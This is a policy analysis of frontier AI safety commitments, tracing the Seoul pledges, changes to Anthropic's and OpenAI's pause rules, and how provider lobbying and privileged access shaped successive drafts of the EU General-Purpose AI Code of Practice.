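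On 22 May, 27 countries and the EU agreed to fill the largest gap by developing shared risk thresholds with companies, academics and civil society, and to discuss proposals before the Paris summit. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Donelan said companies would set thresholds beyond which they wouldn't release a model, and countries would set thresholds at which risks became severe. Shared thresholds could have given outsiders a common standard for judging every company's framework, but none became part of the commitments. The only change listed on the official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is the addition of new signatories in February 2025.

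### Who published a framework

Four companies joined the original sixteen: 01.AI and MiniMax from China, and Magic and Nvidia from the United States. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to METR. In March 2026, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, still put the number at twelve, including Anthropic.

Six of the other eight had published nothing that METR counted. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that IBM had summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework on AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also reports that eight signatories had broken their promise, including all three Chinese ones. But seventeen developers in China made their own voluntary commitments in 2024 and promised to define "realistic" baselines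 for risk, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025).

A company can publish a framework and still leave out the promise to stop. METR recorded which frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and which had conditions for halting development. Sorting the twenty signatories by those two tests gives this picture for December 2025:

| Conditions in the company's framework | Signatories |
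|---|---|
| Halting both deployment and development | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Halting deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Halting development only | Magic, Nvidia |
| Neither | Cohere |
| No framework for severe risks | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Only six of the twenty had written both halves of the Seoul promise into their own frameworks. Those six include most of the best-known developers, so the promise covered more of the frontier than the count suggests. But a developer can include a condition in its framework without making it demanding. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that commitments in the twelve frameworks are often too vague to determine whether a company has kept them.

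### Anthropic drops its pause

Anthropic began to loosen its policy five months after Seoul. In October 2024 it removed the sixfold safety buffer from its tests and extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing, and that the science could not yet support a precise buffer. Anthropic also widened an escape clause. The 2023 policy had allowed it to relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The new version said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

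The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed the commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic also turned measures it had once promised to take alone, such as protecting model weights from theft by the most capable states, into recommendations for the whole industry. Semafor reported an executive's comment that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

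Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers. In one, it has such a model and no competitor is close. In the other, all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. If a careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. Its argument is about this last case, where a binding promise would hurt it most.

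Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first disliked the change but later came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place and added public Risk Reports every three to six months, which also cover some models it uses only internally. But Williams and Freund worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness.

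Anthropic has argued that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Every Seoul signatory has the same incentive, because under Commitment IV each company decides for itself whether it must stop, and would bear the cost of stopping.

It is hard to say whether Anthropic broke its Seoul promise. Its current policy has no general commitment matching Commitment IV, which had no exception for careless competitors. But Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, as the preamble requires. The commitments created no body that could settle the question.

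### OpenAI's promise meets a real case

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this drew criticism. OpenAI kept its rule that it would halt development of a model with "Critical" abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards.

That rule was tested in August 2026, when OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI was also dealing with a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding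 good results, on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

This is the best evidence so far that a threshold a company sets for itself can slow it down even when that hurts the company. OpenAI acted because Astra might have crossed the threshold, without waiting for proof. But some Astra training continued under stricter security, and OpenAI did not say whether its new measures met the Critical standard in its framework. It also announced that it would revise the framework. OpenAI set the threshold, judged the evidence and chose the response itself, as the Seoul text allows.

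### Fuller documents and newer pledges

Although some rules have become looser, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute still thought the frameworks had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

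Some companies now cover their legal duties in a separate document from their voluntary commitments. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for Californian and European requirements. It described its older framework as the foundation and said it includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has separated its documents in a similar way. Promises that exceed the law are therefore mainly in the voluntary document, which a company can rewrite without asking a regulator.

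Governments and companies have since agreed new pledges. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment centred on internal controls and independent audits, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Audits could address the main weakness of the Seoul text if the auditors are allowed to judge a company's thresholds as well as its compliance with them. In December, after two months of negotiation, several of the same companies accepted the ten Dumfries House Principles. This time the drafter is on record as the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

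## Who had access to the drafting of the EU Code of Practice

Model providers had more opportunities than anyone else to speak to the drafters of the EU Code. We can work out who had access, and when, because the European Commission published three drafts, named the thirteen people in charge of writing them and announced many of the meetings. The drafting of the Seoul commitments, by comparison, left almost no public record.

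### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

On 30 September 2024, nearly 1,000 people joined the online meeting that opened the process, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place online*. They included model providers, companies that build products on their models, civil society groups and academics. Four working groups covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risk, technical safeguards, and companies' internal risk management. Independent chairs and vice-chairs led each group, gathered comments and wrote the drafts. The last three groups produced the safety and security chapter.

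The Commission said it had selected the chairs for expertise and independence while seeking a balance of countries and genders. Their published biographies list no current job at a model provider, though Alexander Zacherl had worked at DeepMind. Four of the thirteen had first-hand knowledge of the British work on frontier safety. Yoshua Bengio had advised the taskforce, Zacherl had helped build the AI Safety Institute's research team, and Nitarshan Rajkumar had co-founded the institute while advising the Technology Secretary. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *From Turing to Tomorrow*, had spent time in the Cabinet Office. Ideas from the British list could have entered the first EU draft through these four without any company asking for them.

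In each round, participants met in their working groups and sent written comments, while providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The calendar below draws on the European Commission's March 2025 timeline, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and on other announcements and press reports.

| Stage | Open to registered participants | For model providers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first draft (14 November 2024) | Written consultation; opening meeting on 30 September | Workshop on 23 October |
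| After the first draft | Working groups in the week of 18 November; written comments | Workshops |
| After the second draft (19 December 2024) | Working groups from 13 to 17 January; written comments by 15 January | Workshops in the week of 20 January |
| After the third draft (11 March 2025) | Working groups in the week of 17 March; written comments by 30 March | Workshops in the week of 24 March |
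| Before the final text (10 July 2025) | No scheduled drafting round | Private talks with leading companies in June |

Providers thus spoke with the chairs three weeks before a first draft existed. Other participants could influence that draft through the written consultation, which drew almost 430 replies, but they couldn't use it to answer drafters' follow-up questions.

The fast pace of drafting made personal contact more valuable. The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published, written by independent experts* (2024), and they published the second draft five weeks after the first. In their opening statement to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they said they had concentrated on clarifications and essential details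 because time was short. The next deadline for written comments fell before the working groups on governance and copyright had met to discuss the draft. Providers could still raise points in their workshops the following week.

### What the investigation found

Most of what is known about the atmosphere of these meetings comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation published with the German group LobbyControl in late April 2025. Both organisations campaign against corporate influence on policy. They interviewed insiders, some anonymously, and read lobby papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments.

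A reported list of invitees to the provider workshops included fifteen American companies, nearly half of the total, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. It also included several European developers, such as Mistral. MLex's *AI model providers to begin workshop discussions on EU code of practice on Oct. 23* had also reported that OpenAI, Google and Meta were invited to the first workshop, which was closed to the public. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops.

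Those organisations had to rely on crowded working group meetings. Participants submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted on which ones they wanted answered. The AI Office usually took the ten most popular, though sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights organisation, said the meetings had no chat function and participants could react to speakers only with emojis. According to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, up to ten preselected participants could speak at each meeting. But the deadline to apply to speak could pass before participants had seen the document under discussion.

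Participants also had trouble finding allies. Nicole Pfister Fetz, who runs the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of individual participants but did not receive one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards.

Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft, when providers had already been meeting the chairs for five months. Van der Geest said the organisers told the groups that only minor changes were still possible.

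The investigators had a cause to promote, and readers cannot question their anonymous sources. But the Commission's own announcements confirm the most important points. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice drafting process* (2024) announced workshops for providers in addition to the working groups. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published, written by independent experts* (2025) described extra workshops for civil society and for companies that use the models as still only planned.

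The charge about minutes is harder to verify. The workshops took place under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not say who said it. Because the workshops were closed, the Commission promised all participants high-level minutes and repeated the promise in December. The investigators' sources said participants never received them. If so, the other organisations did not know what providers had told the chairs and could not rebut it.

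Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels, according to Kroet's Euronews article *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. His statement is difficult to reconcile with the Commission's announcement of a separate channel for providers.

### Why the Commission met providers separately

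In October 2024 the Commission had openly defended the separate channel, arguing that providers were the main companies the Code addressed and so should be able to discuss its content with the people writing it. It said the chairs would lead the discussions and ask questions, for example about providers' consultation replies.

That is a reasonable way to learn whether a rule can work. Suppose a draft requires a test before training begins, and a developer says the test gives meaningful results only on a finished model. The chairs can ask which tests would work earlier, or whether the real problem is cost. They would learn much less from a single question on Slido.

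In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that model developers were "heavily outweighed" by other stakeholders. It was right about the numbers. The list of invited providers had roughly 30 names, while the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations in all. If votes decide which questions reach the chairs, a group that small can be outvoted every time.

But the majority included European corporations, small businesses, academics, writers and rights groups, who often wanted different things. Many civil society organisations had only one or two people to follow the whole process, while the large companies had full policy teams. Providers could be outnumbered in the working groups and still have the most effective access to the chairs.

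Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, suggested that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise. The AI Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society, but the Office did so while giving providers direct access. This is a better defense of the provider workshops than of the delay in offering civil society the same. Developers know more than outsiders about running model evaluations, but they have no comparable advantage in deciding how seriously to take discrimination or what writers are owed when a company trains a model on their books.

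### The final months

The Commission had planned to publish the final text in May 2025. After criticism of the third draft, the process paused and officials consulted providers, according to MediaLaws.

On 10 June, *EU executive pushes on with AI models code of practice despite possible law delay* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that bilateral discussions were under way that week to secure leading AI companies' support for the Code. On 30 June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) alleged that a few leading American companies had received exclusive access to the latest version of the text.

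Paul Nemitz was a senior Commission official until he retired in 2025, and Amin Oueslati worked on the AI Act at The Future Society, a non-profit. They were well placed to hear about such access, but they did not name any company that received it or give a source. Bertuzzi's report partly supports them by confirming the private talks. Bertuzzi also reported that the companies did not yet know what was in the crucial copyright provisions, so by 10 June they had probably seen at most part of the text.

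The AI Office also planned a workshop for early July on the final Code and the "benefits of signing", according to an internal document described by Kroet (2025) in *EU Commission to stage workshop in effort to push companies to sign AI Code*. On 10 July, ordinary participants received a message, reproduced in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, thanking them for their work and telling them that the Code was already public. A day later, Meta, Google and OpenAI said they were still studying the Code, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. This is only weak evidence that they hadn't seen the full text before publication, because a company that knows a late draft well will still want its lawyers to read the final version.

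There is good evidence for the private talks in June, but less for early access to the full text. The talks make influence hard to trace because the Commission published no draft between 11 March and 10 July. If a clause changed in that period, outsiders cannot tell whether the chairs were responding to the written comments from March or to what companies said privately in June.

The chairs have said little about access to the drafting. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs responsible for the safety chapter wrote that it incorporated feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts. They considered it the best framework of its kind in the world, but said it had required "difficult trade-offs" and that they had faced "challenging legal constraints". They did not say what they had traded away or who had wanted it.

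In the same statement, the chairs told the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff, create a team to watch developments at the frontier, and set up a dedicated channel for whistleblowers. This suggests that they were willing to challenge the Commission in public. They also disclosed that they had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. With so few companies affected, each had a strong reason to press its case, and the chairs had a practical reason to listen.

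In August 2025, Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* called for a public report on the design of the process, including which meetings should be closed and how drafters can deal with lobbying by some of the world's most powerful companies. The paper also praised the process as transparent and inclusive, which describes the working groups better than the June talks.

### The consultants

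*EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models to external consultants* (Bertuzzi, July 2024) reported that contractors would manage the drafting process for the AI Office. They were Wavestone, a French consultancy; Intellera, an Italian consultancy; and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank.

Corporate Europe Observatory found that Wavestone, Intellera and the think tank CEPS all had ties to model providers. Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already supporting the AI Office. Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, called itself a key partner of companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business were corporate members of CEPS. Corporate members pay between €15,000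 and €30,000 a year and have a say in its research priorities.

How much these ties matter depends on what the consultants did. Insiders said the consultants dealt with stakeholders, handled communications and prepared meetings. They also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters, which was probably their best opportunity to affect the Code, because a chair with hundreds of submissions may read only the summary of an argument. But the investigators gave no example of a distorted summary, and Wavestone declined to say which tasks the consortium performed.

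On 4 June 2025, the two campaign groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the Commission had not answered the groups' follow-up questions. The groups argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in rules on general-purpose AI, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. The Commission's tender had ruled out contractors whose conflicting interests might harm their work.

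The groups could cite a precedent from 2020, when the Ombudsman criticised the Commission for hiring the investment firm BlackRock to study environmental and social rules for banks without properly considering the firm's conflicts of interest (Keating, *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor*). However, Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that ties to providers are not automatically a conflict of interest and that the Commission has wide discretion in choosing consultants. He thought the arrangement could be legal and still be a problem for democratic legitimacy.

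The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, does not appear to have published any decision on the complaint. The European Ombudsman's *Search inquiries* lists recent conflict-of-interest cases up to October 2026, and none of them is about the Code's consultants. Nor are any of the lobbying cases that the European Ombudsman lists for the same period. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports three open inquiries related to AI, all on other subjects. Anjinho may have declined to open an inquiry, or the groups may have dropped the matter.

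One of the three open inquiries concerns the Code. A Member of the European Parliament complained that the Code seemed to excuse providers, in some circumstances, from recording energy use that the AI Act requires them to record. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission had replied that it could judge only whether the Code as a whole was adequate and could not amend it. That makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for a particular clause, because the chairs who wrote the clauses have finished their work and the Commission, whose officials organised the process and met the companies, says it could not change them.

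### Refusing to sign as leverage

As in Seoul, companies could decline to sign. The Commission wanted the biggest providers to sign, which gave those providers bargaining power. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without them, and that officials would therefore concede enough to win their signatures. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that some in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by who signed it, and that companies were exploiting this to weaken the text.

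Meta used this power most openly. In February 2025 its global policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said Meta would not sign the Code as it then stood, and Google cast doubt on its participation. About a week later, at the Paris summit, Commissioner Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". She may have been trying to win the companies back, but the Commission was cutting regulation across many policy areas at the time, so she might have said the same without any threat.

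A threat not to sign works only while the company might still sign. Once Meta had publicly refused, the drafters had more to gain by satisfying undecided companies. Google and OpenAI did not commit either way until after publication, so they probably had more leverage in June than Meta did, even though they were less vocal.

Both then signed. Google's Kent Walker warned that the Code risked slowing AI development in Europe, and *AI Act* (2025), a statement from the technology industry association CCIA Europe, called the final text a disproportionate burden. Companies risk little by making such complaints, and they have reason to complain even about rules they can live with, because they may want lenient enforcement or a softer revision later. Meta refused to sign in July, and Kaplan said the Code's "over-reach" would throttle frontier AI in Europe. That refusal is stronger evidence that the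 companies did not get everything they wanted, since Meta gave up the easier route to compliance.

The Code has separate chapters, so a company can also refuse part of it, as xAI did by signing only the safety and security chapter. This limits companies' leverage over the safety rules, because a company that objects mainly to the copyright chapter can still sign the safety chapter.

The Commission also had power of its own, because every provider in the EU market has to obey the AI Act, whereas companies that refused to sign the Seoul commitments took on no duties. It could even have given the Code general validity through an implementing act, which would have bound providers whether or not they signed. Nemitz and Oueslati urged it to do so, perhaps with a stricter text, if companies refused to sign. The Commission chose persuasion instead. When the Code appeared, Virkkunen invited providers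 to sign, saying it was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Signatories now have further access through a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code. At its fourth meeting, in July 2026, they discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in safety frameworks, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Under these clauses, a company judges its model by how much risk it adds to what other models already pose. How strictly the AI Office interprets the clauses could matter as much as the Code's wording, which the chairs settled in 2025.

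### Pressure from Washington

American companies also had political reasons to hold back. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance attacked European AI regulation at the Paris summit, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs against governments that taxed or fined American technology companies. In April, the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, the Mission considered the Code too burdensome and wanted the EU to pause implementation of the AI Act. The Commission confirmed receiving the letter.

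An EU official told Euronews in May that American companies had been "very proactive" but seemed to be pulling back because of the change of administration, Kroet reported. Nemitz and Oueslati thought some were refusing to sign to show support for the US government. This would have made bargaining harder for the Commission, because if a company mainly wanted to please Washington, the chairs might not get its signature even if they removed the clauses it complained about.

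The letter came after the third draft, so it cannot explain anything the chairs had weakened by then. Vance's speech and the tariff threat came early enough to have influenced that draft, but there is no public evidence that officials passed the pressure on to the chairs. Like Washington, the heads of leading European companies wanted a delay, and Chatham House notes that they asked for a two-year pause in early July. The Commission published the Code a few days later, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August.

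## What developers asked to change in the EU Code, and what changed

Germany's public lobby register contains three papers in which Microsoft and Google explained what they wanted from the EU Code's safety rules. Microsoft objected to the second draft in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025) and to the third in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Google's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* (2025) is about the second draft.

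Microsoft sent its papers to the economy ministry on 10 February and 8 April 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024). Google sent its paper to the finance ministry on 17 February, according to Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2024). By then, the drafters' deadlines for written comments had passed. The papers are a good record of what the companies wanted, but they don't show that the drafters read them. The drafters may have heard the same points in the workshops for providers, or from the national officials they also met. The papers are also an incomplete record, because Google sent the economy ministry another paper, 102 pages long, on 15 January.

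The table follows eleven requests through the drafts. The companies got all of what they asked for in four cases (one only probable), part of it in four, and none of it in three.

| Request | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make external evaluation before release optional | Required if the provider can't show that its model adds no risk, or lacks expertise | Required unless the model is as safe as one on the market | Required, with a similar exemption | Refused |
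| Loosen rules on evaluators' access and qualifications | "Non-restrictive" access after release; general expertise | Online access is enough; detailed qualifications | Free access to several versions; qualification criteria remain | Partly granted |
| Drop numerical performance indicators | Dozens proposed | None | None | Granted |
| Drop six-monthly reports | Reviews every six months | Updates after material changes; yearly framework review | Six-monthly updates for the most capable models, with exceptions | Partly granted |
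| Drop early adequacy assessments | Framework assessment within four weeks of notifying the AI Office | Separate assessment of each model within four weeks | No separate assessment; a report on each model at release | Granted |
| Reduce public reporting | Publish frameworks and model reports, with redactions | Publish only where necessary to assess and limit risk | Publish summaries, only where necessary | Granted |
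| Keep reports of near-misses voluntary | Encouraged | Required as part of a serious incident report | Required where connected to a serious incident | Refused |
| Take harmful manipulation off the mandatory list | Listed | Listed | Listed | Refused |
| Test models only, and not the systems built on them | Test models within systems; make licensees test too | Take foreseeable systems into account | Take foreseeable systems into account; monitor the provider's own | Partly granted |
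| Test only in languages the provider claims to support | Major European languages or supported ones | Best efforts to cover all major European languages | Main rule on evaluations names no languages | Probably granted |
| Take illegal discrimination off the mandatory list | Listed | Optional | Provider must consider it but may rule it out | Partly granted |

The totals say little about how much the companies gained, because a rule on testing languages matters far less than one on external evaluation.

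### External evaluation before release

In March 2025, external evaluation before release was still "fiercely contested", according to the *Position Statement* (2025) of interface, a European think tank. The think tank wanted the Code to require strict third-party assessments.

The dispute went back to the first draft. In notes that the European Commission published with the second draft, the drafters wrote that some people had asked for stricter rules and others wanted external evaluation to be entirely voluntary. Providers in particular argued that the field of outside evaluators was too young and feared that a requirement would turn into a system of prior approval.

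The drafters chose to require outside evaluators for a particular risk if a provider lacked the expertise to assess that risk itself, or if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market. A provider that searched in good faith and found nobody qualified could rely on its own tests and explain why. It could also disagree with the evaluators, as long as it recorded the disagreement in its report to the AI Office.

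Google still objected that mandatory third-party assessments contradicted the AI Act's risk-based approach, might expose sensitive intellectual property and would create bottlenecks. But the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required them for every systemic risk that a provider had identified, unless the model was as safe as one already on the market or a close derivative of a safe one. It also replaced the loose test of "sufficient evidence" with specific conditions. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that disliked much of the draft, approved of making it harder for providers to exempt themselves.

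The third draft did make some concessions. The drafters delayed the requirement until 2 November 2025, explaining that people still doubted there were enough good evaluators. They also let a provider turn down an evaluator who would not protect its commercial secrets, even if nobody else was qualified. A provider that found no evaluator would have to treat the missing assessment as added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

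Industry groups continued to object to "burdensome" external assessments, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Microsoft proposed in April that the Code encourage external evaluation rather than require it, and only when the model posed additional risks, the provider lacked the expertise to assess them, and the provider could find a qualified evaluator. Under that rule, a company with the expertise to assess its own model would not be encouraged to have outsiders test it, however dangerous the model was.

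Microsoft argued that Recital 114, part of the AI Act's introductory text, lets providers choose internal or external testing as appropriate. The drafters had cited the same recital in support of their conditional rule, so it did not settle the question. Microsoft's better argument was practical: few outsiders could test for these risks, and the field was still working out how to tell whether a test was valid. That is a reason to excuse a provider that can't find a good evaluator, which the draft already did, but a weak reason to excuse one that can.

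Others pushed in the opposite direction while leading companies were holding private talks with officials. In a June 2025 letter, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and other experts asked for mandatory outside testing.

The drafters kept the requirement. According to a wiki article on the Code, Appendix 3.5 of the final text requires a provider to have independent outsiders evaluate its model unless the model is "similarly safe" to one that already meets the Code's conditions, or the provider can't appoint a qualified evaluator. A provider that uses either exemption must justify it in its report to the AI Office. The letter may have helped protect the clause, but the drafters had already decided on a requirement by March, and they had heard demands for mandatory testing since the first draft.

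### What counts as "similarly safe"

Providers probably had more influence on the exemption for similar models than on the requirement itself. The exemption was already in the second draft, before Microsoft and Google wrote their February papers. In their notes, the drafters presented the conditional rule as a response to the conflicting comments, including providers' complaint that external assessment might be unnecessary and onerous. This is better evidence of influence than a match between a request and a clause, because the drafters gave the complaint as a reason. But they also cited Recital 114, and they might have written some such exemption even if no provider had complained.

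The second draft counted two models as similar if they matched so closely in design, training, abilities and safeguards that most AI safety researchers would expect them to have very similar risk profiles. That would have been hard to check without a survey. The third draft instead required the new model to score no higher than the old one on tests of relevant abilities and risks. The new model also could not have extra capabilities, handle extra kinds of input, or cause harm in any new way that the provider could foresee.

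Under the final text, providers also compare benchmark results, and they compare models one risk at a time. The older model is called a safe reference model. In the version that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, a model can qualify if it was on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared. It can also qualify if it went through the chapter's full risk assessment, the provider found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office received the report. In either case, the provider must know enough about the model to make the comparison, which the Code assumes for models the provider built itself.

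Suppose a company released Model A in June 2025, a few weeks before the chapter appeared. In 2026 it builds a cheaper Model B, which scores no higher than A on tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks and has no new features that would raise either risk. The company can use A as the reference and release B without outside evaluation of those risks, even if no outsider ever tested A. It then builds Model C, which is no better at biology but much better at breaking into computer networks. C needs outside evaluation for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

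This is a sensible way to save effort, since testing B again would teach little if A's risks were well understood. But they may not have been. Under the Code, older models may qualify because of when they were released. Newer ones have to go through the assessment, but it might have had no outside evaluator if the provider found nobody qualified. Model D could then become the reference for Model E without an outsider having tested either.

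The exemption also depends on benchmarks that detect the relevant danger. If both models pass a test easily, the test can't show that one is much more capable than the other. The provider makes the comparison itself, although the AI Office can read its reasoning and challenge it.

The third draft set the cut-off for older models at 2 May 2025, and the final text moved it to 10 July, the day of publication. This gave models released in those ten weeks an easier route to reference status. They included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which the drafters named as one of the most advanced models on the EU market. But the cut-off may have moved only because the Code was late, since the AI Act had set 2 May as the date by which it should be ready.

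The exemption should matter less for the most capable models. A developer usually releases a new flagship because it can do more than the last one, and if the new model scores higher on a dangerous ability, the developer can't use the older model to avoid evaluating that risk. The exemption is more useful for smaller models and those from developers that are catching up.

### Access and qualifications

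The second draft called for providers to give outside researchers "non-restrictive access" to models after release. Microsoft objected that companies normally give access only to selected evaluators, under strict guidelines, with security and confidentiality restrictions. It wanted the Code to recognise other methods too, such as bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws).

The drafters dropped the phrase from the third draft and explained that access through an API, an online connection for querying a model, would be enough. But they also asked providers to supply free credits for research and access to versions without certain safeguards. In the final text, providers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and both versions' written reasoning where available. Providers may not retaliate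 against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. Models that count as similarly safe are exempt here as well.

Microsoft therefore got rid of wording it disliked, but the Code still requires a good deal of access. Much the same happened with qualifications. The third draft set detailed standards for the people who test models, because many people had found the second draft too vague about expertise. Microsoft complained that requirements such as a PhD favoured one kind of evaluator, but a PhD was only one example of how to qualify. Others were three years of relevant work experience and having built a widely used test. The final text still has qualification criteria, and a provider must use them to explain its choice of outside evaluator.

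### Fewer targets and less paperwork

The second draft contained dozens of possible key performance indicators, most with numerical targets. Under one, a company would aim to spend 75% as many engineering hours on drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities as it spent on its largest non-safety project. Under another, large companies would spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety work, unless they released only open-source models.

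Microsoft argued that targets for engineering hours would lock in current methods when companies should be automating them. Google wrote that the indicators created "perverse incentives" and distracted from real safety. The drafters removed every indicator from the third draft and told readers not to expect any in the final Code. They said that many could be gamed and that one set might have created perverse incentives.

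The drafters used the same phrase as Google, but it is a common phrase and describes a real problem. A company could meet the 10% target by relabelling ordinary research as exploratory safety work. The drafters had also called the indicators preliminary from the start and asked for comments on them. They had good reasons to make this change even if providers had not wanted it. However, outsiders lost some figures they could have used to compare companies.

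The evidence that developers influenced the Code is better for the six-monthly reports. The second draft required providers to reassess a released model's risks at least every six months, and to check on a similar schedule whether their safety framework was still adequate. Six months after release, they also had to check whether they had followed the framework. Google complained that reports every six months kept essential staff away from core business. Microsoft called the schedule redundant and wanted updates only when a model's risks changed substantially.

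In the third draft, the drafters required companies to update a model's report only after a material change and to review their frameworks at least once a year. They dropped the separate check on whether a company had followed its framework. In their notes, they said they made these changes because many stakeholders, "in particular providers", thought the old system created too much paperwork for too little benefit and strongly preferred reviews that responded to changes. The changes were not necessarily bad, since a report that repeats the last one is no use to anyone, and the drafters also wanted to simplify the Code.

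The drafters then reversed part of the concession. In the final text, a provider must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, counts as similarly safe, or will be replaced by a more capable one within a month. The yearly framework review again covers whether the provider followed its own rules. The drafters made these changes between March and July, a period that included the private talks with companies, so those talks did not simply weaken the text.

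Record-keeping rules became stricter throughout the drafting. Providers had to keep documents about serious incidents for at least 12 months under the second draft, 36 months under the third and five years under the final text. The drafters attributed the first increase to several requests for a longer period.

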